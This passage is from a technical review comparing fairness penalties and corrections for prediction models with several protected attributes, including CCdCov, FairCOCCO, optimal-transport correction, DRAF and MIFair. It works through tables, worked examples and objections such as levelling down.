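$$|s_i-s_j|=\sqrt{\sum_k |s_{i,k}-s_{j,k}|^2}.$$

They prove that the penalty splits into single-attribute terms and a joint term $\eta$:

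$$\mathrm{CCdCov}=\sum_k \mathrm{dCov}^2(\hat y,s_k)+\eta(\hat y,s).$$

The joint term $\eta$ comes from the square root in the straight-line distance. This distance is shorter than the sum of two people's differences on each attribute whenever they differ on more than one, and $\eta$ captures the effect of that gap. If the distance were equal to the sum, $\eta$ would vanish and CCdCov would miss the same disparities as the summed penalty. In the earlier gerrymandering example, where young men and older women get 0.6 and everyone else gets 0.4, the single-attribute terms are zero and $\eta$ is 0.015 (with sex and age coded as 0 and 1).

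$\eta$ alone is not a measure of subgroup unfairness, because it can be negative. If all the men get 0.6 and all the women get 0.4, $\eta$ is −0.015.

CCdCov measures only the dependence between the predictions and the attributes, so it can reach zero however closely ethnicity and age are associated. The part of JdCov that training can change can also reach zero, so CCdCov's advantage is smaller than Lee and colleagues suggest. Still, CCdCov's value is easier to interpret, and it adds no constant that could distort a stopping rule.

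Its main weakness is that the result depends on how the developer codes the attributes. In the COMPAS coding, a 20-year age difference counts as 0.26 and a difference in ethnicity as 1.41. Two people who differ in both are 1.44 apart, so the age difference adds almost nothing to the distance.

Suppose a dataset has two ethnic groups and two ages, 25 and 45, with the same number of people in each of the four subgroups. A model predicts 0.6 for half the people and 0.4 for the other half. The table shows how CCdCov depends on who gets the higher prediction and on how the attributes are coded.

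| Who gets 0.6 | Age scaled to 0–1 | Age in years | Both differences rescaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ethnic group | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| One age group | 0.007 | 0.966 | 0.035 |
| The young in one ethnic group and the old in the other | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.015 |

When age is scaled to 0–1, the penalty for the ethnic gap is about nine times the penalty for an equal age gap, but when age is measured in years, the penalty for the age gap is 26 times that for the ethnic gap. A developer should therefore choose the scales deliberately, for example by making the average difference between two people the same for every attribute. Changing a scale also changes the effect of a given λ, so it requires a new sweep of λ.

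### Kernel measures and conditional distance covariance

Liu, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) developed FairCOCCO, an earlier penalty with the same target, in *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes*. It uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two values are, to check a very large set of nonlinear features of the predictions for correlation with nonlinear features of the attributes. With a suitable kernel, the penalty is zero only if the predictions are independent of the attributes. It treats the attributes jointly, so it detects gerrymandering, and it accepts continuous attributes such as age.

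FairCOCCO also avoids a problem with distance covariance, which falls when a model merely compresses its predictions. Liu and colleagues set the kernel's width to the median distance between people. If the developer recomputes that width during training, halving every prediction leaves the penalty unchanged.

The coding problem remains, however. With the COMPAS coding and a single kernel of width 1.41 for all the attributes, two people 20 years apart in age have a similarity of 0.98, while two people of different ethnicities have a similarity of 0.61.

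The method is also slow, because the exact calculation inverts a matrix. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of people, compared with the square for distance covariance. Doubling the batch size makes the kernel calculation take eight times as long, and the distance calculation four times. Liu and colleagues use small batches and a simplified matrix of rank $r$, which reduces the running time to the order of $r^2n$.

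*Bridging Fairness Gaps* (Huang and Liu, 2024) uses ordinary distance covariance for demographic parity and a conditional version for equalized odds. Equalized odds requires predictions to be independent of the protected attributes among people with the same true outcome. Under this criterion, a model can give young people higher risk scores on average if they reoffend more often. Conditional distance covariance measures the dependence between predictions and protected attributes among people with similar outcomes, and averages it over outcomes.

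They tested both on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, by predicting the label "attractive" while protecting gender and youth together. The gaps in the table are averages over pairs of groups, in percentage points. FERMI is an existing method that penalises a form of mutual information, another measure of dependence.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
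| None | 82.1% | 34.6 | 24.4 |
| Distance covariance | 77.5% | 23.3 | 8.1 |
| Conditional distance covariance | 77.7% | 23.5 | 7.8 |
| FERMI | 76.9% | 22.6 | 9.4 |

Both penalties cut the equalized odds gap by about two-thirds, but the demographic parity gap by only a third. The differences between the penalties are within the variation across runs, so the choice of criterion mattered little here. On CelebA, ordinary distance covariance added one minute to a 45-minute training run and the conditional version added ten. FERMI took more than six hours.

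Huang and Liu don't choose λ from a curve. After each pass through the data, they increase it by a multiple of the measured dependence:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+\beta\,\psi.$$

Their estimate of the dependence can't be negative, so λ never falls. Sampling noise also makes the estimate positive for a perfectly fair model that gives varied predictions, so λ would keep rising until training stops. If fairness gets worse beyond some λ, the procedure can't return to a lower value.

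### Sequential correction by optimal transport

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, adjust a model's predictions after training. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. The correction for one attribute has four steps:

1. Work out the distribution of predictions in each group.
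2. Find each person's rank within their own group, such as the 70th percentile.
3. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group.
4. Give the person the average of those predictions, weighted by group size.

As a formula,

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x,a)=\sum_{a'}p_{a'}\,Q_{a'}\big(F_a(f(x,a))\big),$$

where $F_a$ turns a prediction into a rank in group $a$, $Q_{a'}$ turns a rank into a prediction in group $a'$, and $p_{a'}$ is the group's share of the population. Every group then has the same distribution, and nobody's rank within their own group changes. For a second attribute, the developer repeats the steps on the corrected predictions. *EquiPy* (2025) provides a Python package for this.

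Hu and colleagues prove that the order of the corrections doesn't affect the final predictions. Their proof uses the fact that a correctly weighted average of group averages equals the overall average, so it applies to a procedure that corrects for ethnicity separately among the young and the old, and then corrects for age. But their formula for each step compares everyone in the minority with everyone in the majority. The two procedures can give different results when the attributes are associated.

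In the counted example, the result depends on which attribute the developer corrects for first. The developer adds a tiny random amount to each score to break ties and uses the whole-group formula. If the developer corrects for age first, everyone ends up at about 0.45 and both gaps disappear. Correcting for ethnicity first produces the scores from the earlier example of full ethnic parity, which still have an age gap. Correcting for age then closes that gap but reopens the ethnic one. The minority now averages 0.435 and the majority 0.465, a gap half as large as the original and in the opposite direction.

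Correcting within subgroups makes the order irrelevant again, but it requires a good estimate of the distribution in every combination of attributes, including those with few people. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hu and Ratz (2023) say that a main benefit of the sequential method is that it avoids such small groups. When attributes are associated, a developer can't count on getting both this benefit and a result that doesn't depend on the order.

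The whole-group formula also does not correct gerrymandering, because a gerrymandered model's predictions already have the same distribution in each single-attribute group. Hu and colleagues' unfairness measure adds up the single-attribute gaps, so it does not detect gerrymandering either.

Correcting for attributes one at a time may produce unfair intermediate results even if the final result is fair. In a simulation with three attributes, correcting for one first raised total unfairness, while starting with another lowered it slightly. Hu and colleagues attribute such effects to correlations between the attributes, although their paper describes drawing the simulated attributes independently.

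Another experiment used US census data to predict the incomes of about 600,000 people. Correcting for race alone lowered the average prediction for women outside the minority group. Adding a small correction for gender kept women's average prediction unchanged. Correcting fully for both attributes reduced the sum of the gaps from 0.378 to 0.019 and raised the mean squared error by 9%. This took about nine seconds of computing. On a benchmark with 4,464 records and ten attributes, the sum of the gaps was still 1.05 after correction.

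This method needs each person's protected attributes whenever it makes a prediction, which rules it out for uses such as European insurance pricing, where sex can't be an input.

### A limit for each attribute

Instead of choosing one λ, a developer can set a maximum acceptable disparity $\tau_k$ for each attribute and let training find the strengths:

$$\min_\Theta \mathcal L\quad\text{subject to}\quad \psi_k\le\tau_k\ \text{for every } k.$$

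After each round of training, the algorithm raises $\lambda_k$ if attribute $k$ is over its limit and lowers it if there is room to spare:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\beta(\psi_k-\tau_k)\big).$$

Separate penalty strengths help when a shared λ would reduce one disparity but increase another. In the earlier linear model with a penalty on both attributes, the ethnic disparity starts at 0.40 and the age disparity at 0.05. Suppose the developer wants to halve the ethnic disparity without increasing the age disparity. With one λ, the age disparity rises above 0.05 and returns to it only when λ reaches 4, which adds 0.12 to the squared error. With separate strengths of 1.33 for ethnicity and 2.67 for age, the model meets both limits exactly and adds only 0.053.

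Liu and colleagues object that separate conditions for each attribute add settings to balance and still don't protect combinations of attributes. These settings are easier to choose when they are limits on the amount of disparity rather than abstract penalty strengths. To protect combinations, the developer can add a limit on CCdCov or on the gaps between subgroups.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), which concerns the reward models used to train language models, limits the gap between a reference group and every other combination of attributes. Three genders and three employment statuses make nine groups, which require 16 constraints. The 24 groups in the COMPAS measure would need 46. The number of constraints grows linearly with the number of groups, but each new attribute multiplies the number of groups.

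### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to protect both single attributes and their combinations. Exact parity for every subgroup guarantees parity for each attribute, but a small subgroup gap may not guarantee a small gap for each attribute, because many measures weight each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. For example, suppose there are 16 equally large subgroups, and the rate is 0.6 in all eight subgroups of women and 0.4 in all eight subgroups of men. Each subgroup's weighted gap from the overall average is only 0.006, but the weighted gap for women as a whole is 0.05.

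*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) addresses this for algorithms that sort people into clusters. It measures unfairness as the larger of the subgroup gap and the single-attribute gap, so the measure is small only when both gaps are small.

DRAF, a method for prediction models by Kim and colleagues, protects every group defined by one attribute or by a pair of attributes, and any group defined by all the attributes that has enough people. A single second network, the discriminator, covers all these groups, however many there are. It searches for the weighted mix of group memberships that is easiest to infer from the predictions, and the main model learns to make that mix harder to infer.

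The hardest test was a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 18 protected attributes. Of the 262,144 possible combinations, 1,180 occur, and all but five of those contain at most 1% of the communities. DRAF beat the summed penalty on both subgroup and single-attribute fairness. It also beat GerryFair, a method based on the work of Kearns and colleagues, on single-attribute fairness. Because the methods performed similarly on Adult and the Dutch data, DRAF's added complexity seems worthwhile mainly when there are many attributes.

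*MIFair* (Monnier, George et al., 2026) penalises the mutual information between the predictions and all the attributes jointly. On Adult, with eight subgroups defined by race, sex and relationship status, a strong enough penalty brought every gap between two subgroups below 20 percentage points. The paper describes that threshold as commonly accepted, but it is lenient.

They also compared MIFair with a 2020 method on Adult, this time with 20 subgroups. At the highest strength reported, MIFair was 78.8% accurate and the older method 60.2%. About three-quarters of the people in Adult have incomes below the threshold, so predicting "low income" for everyone would be perfectly fair and about 75% accurate. The older method was therefore less accurate than a constant prediction, and MIFair was only slightly more accurate.

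MIFair estimates the mutual information by counting people in each batch, so each batch must contain enough members of every subgroup. The published version also requires age to be grouped into bands.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) tested another dependence penalty on the four sex-by-race groups in Adult. The penalty had the smallest subgroup gaps and the highest accuracy for the worst-served group of the methods compared. However, four groups in a large dataset are a fairly easy test.

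In experiments on synthetic data, *FairSelect* (2026) found that combining several corrections improved fairness more on average than using one, but some combinations did worse than a single method.

The table compares the main options.

| Method | What a perfect score guarantees | Main cost | Difficulty with associated attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed distance covariances | Parity on each attribute separately | Grows with $n^2$ | Can trade one disparity for another |
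| JdCov | Joint parity, once the constant is subtracted | Grows with $n^2$ | The constant can mislead a stopping rule |
| CCdCov | Joint parity | Grows with $n^2$ | Coding decides which disparity shrinks first |
| FairCOCCO | Joint parity | Grows with $n^3$, less with shortcuts | Coding, if one kernel covers all attributes |
| Sequential transport, whole groups | Parity on each attribute separately | Needs attributes for every prediction | A later correction can undo an earlier one |
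| DRAF | Parity on the chosen groups | Training a second network | Rare combinations may be left out |
| MIFair | Joint parity | Large, varied batches | Rare combinations make estimates unreliable |

### Objections to joint parity

**Lost accuracy.** Joint parity removes all the predictive value of the protected attributes, including any that is legitimate. In the counted example, only age predicts reoffending, so the best model with joint parity on ethnicity and age predicts 0.45 for everyone. Correcting for each additional attribute can remove more information, and Hu and Ratz point out that correcting for every feature would give everyone the same prediction. Equalized odds sacrifices less accuracy when groups differ in their outcomes, but it relies on the recorded outcomes, which are flawed in COMPAS. A developer who considers age a legitimate predictor can leave it out of the penalty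 and monitor the age disparity separately.

Duong and Conrad warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* that measures based on the largest gap are biased upwards when there are many small subgroups, because some will look badly treated by chance alone. Kim and colleagues prove that the estimation error depends mainly on the size of the smallest protected group and only weakly on the number of groups. A developer can therefore add many large groups without loosening the guarantee much, but one tiny group can make it very loose. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, small subgroups weren't reliably treated fairly even when the method included them. People with rare combinations of attributes therefore have little protection, and the only real remedy is more data on them.

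A model can satisfy parity by treating the better-off group worse without helping anyone, which is called levelling down. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that a method that adjusts decision thresholds cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served subgroup.

The same study found that 69.9% of improvements in a race or sex gap came with a worse result for some combination of race and sex. Chance alone would produce much of that figure, and nearly all of the excess over chance came from the threshold method.

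Levelling down also happens outside experiments. Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities as part of a legal settlement over discrimination. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced the disparities the settlement measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The study recommends that future rules address this risk explicitly. Developers of prediction models can watch for levelling down by reporting each group's accuracy alongside the gaps between groups.

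All of these methods require the developer to hold people's protected attributes, which some people may not want to disclose. Kim and colleagues show that DRAF can still use incomplete records. When someone's ethnicity is missing but their sex is known, it applies only the constraints that involve sex. On the Adult dataset with some attributes deleted at random, DRAF balanced accuracy and fairness better than GerryFair, which discards incomplete records.

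*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains separate classifiers for groups that it finds in the data without using protected attributes. It reports smaller disparities than a comparison method that uses those attributes. But the developer still needs the protected attributes of at least a test sample to check whether the disparities have shrunk.
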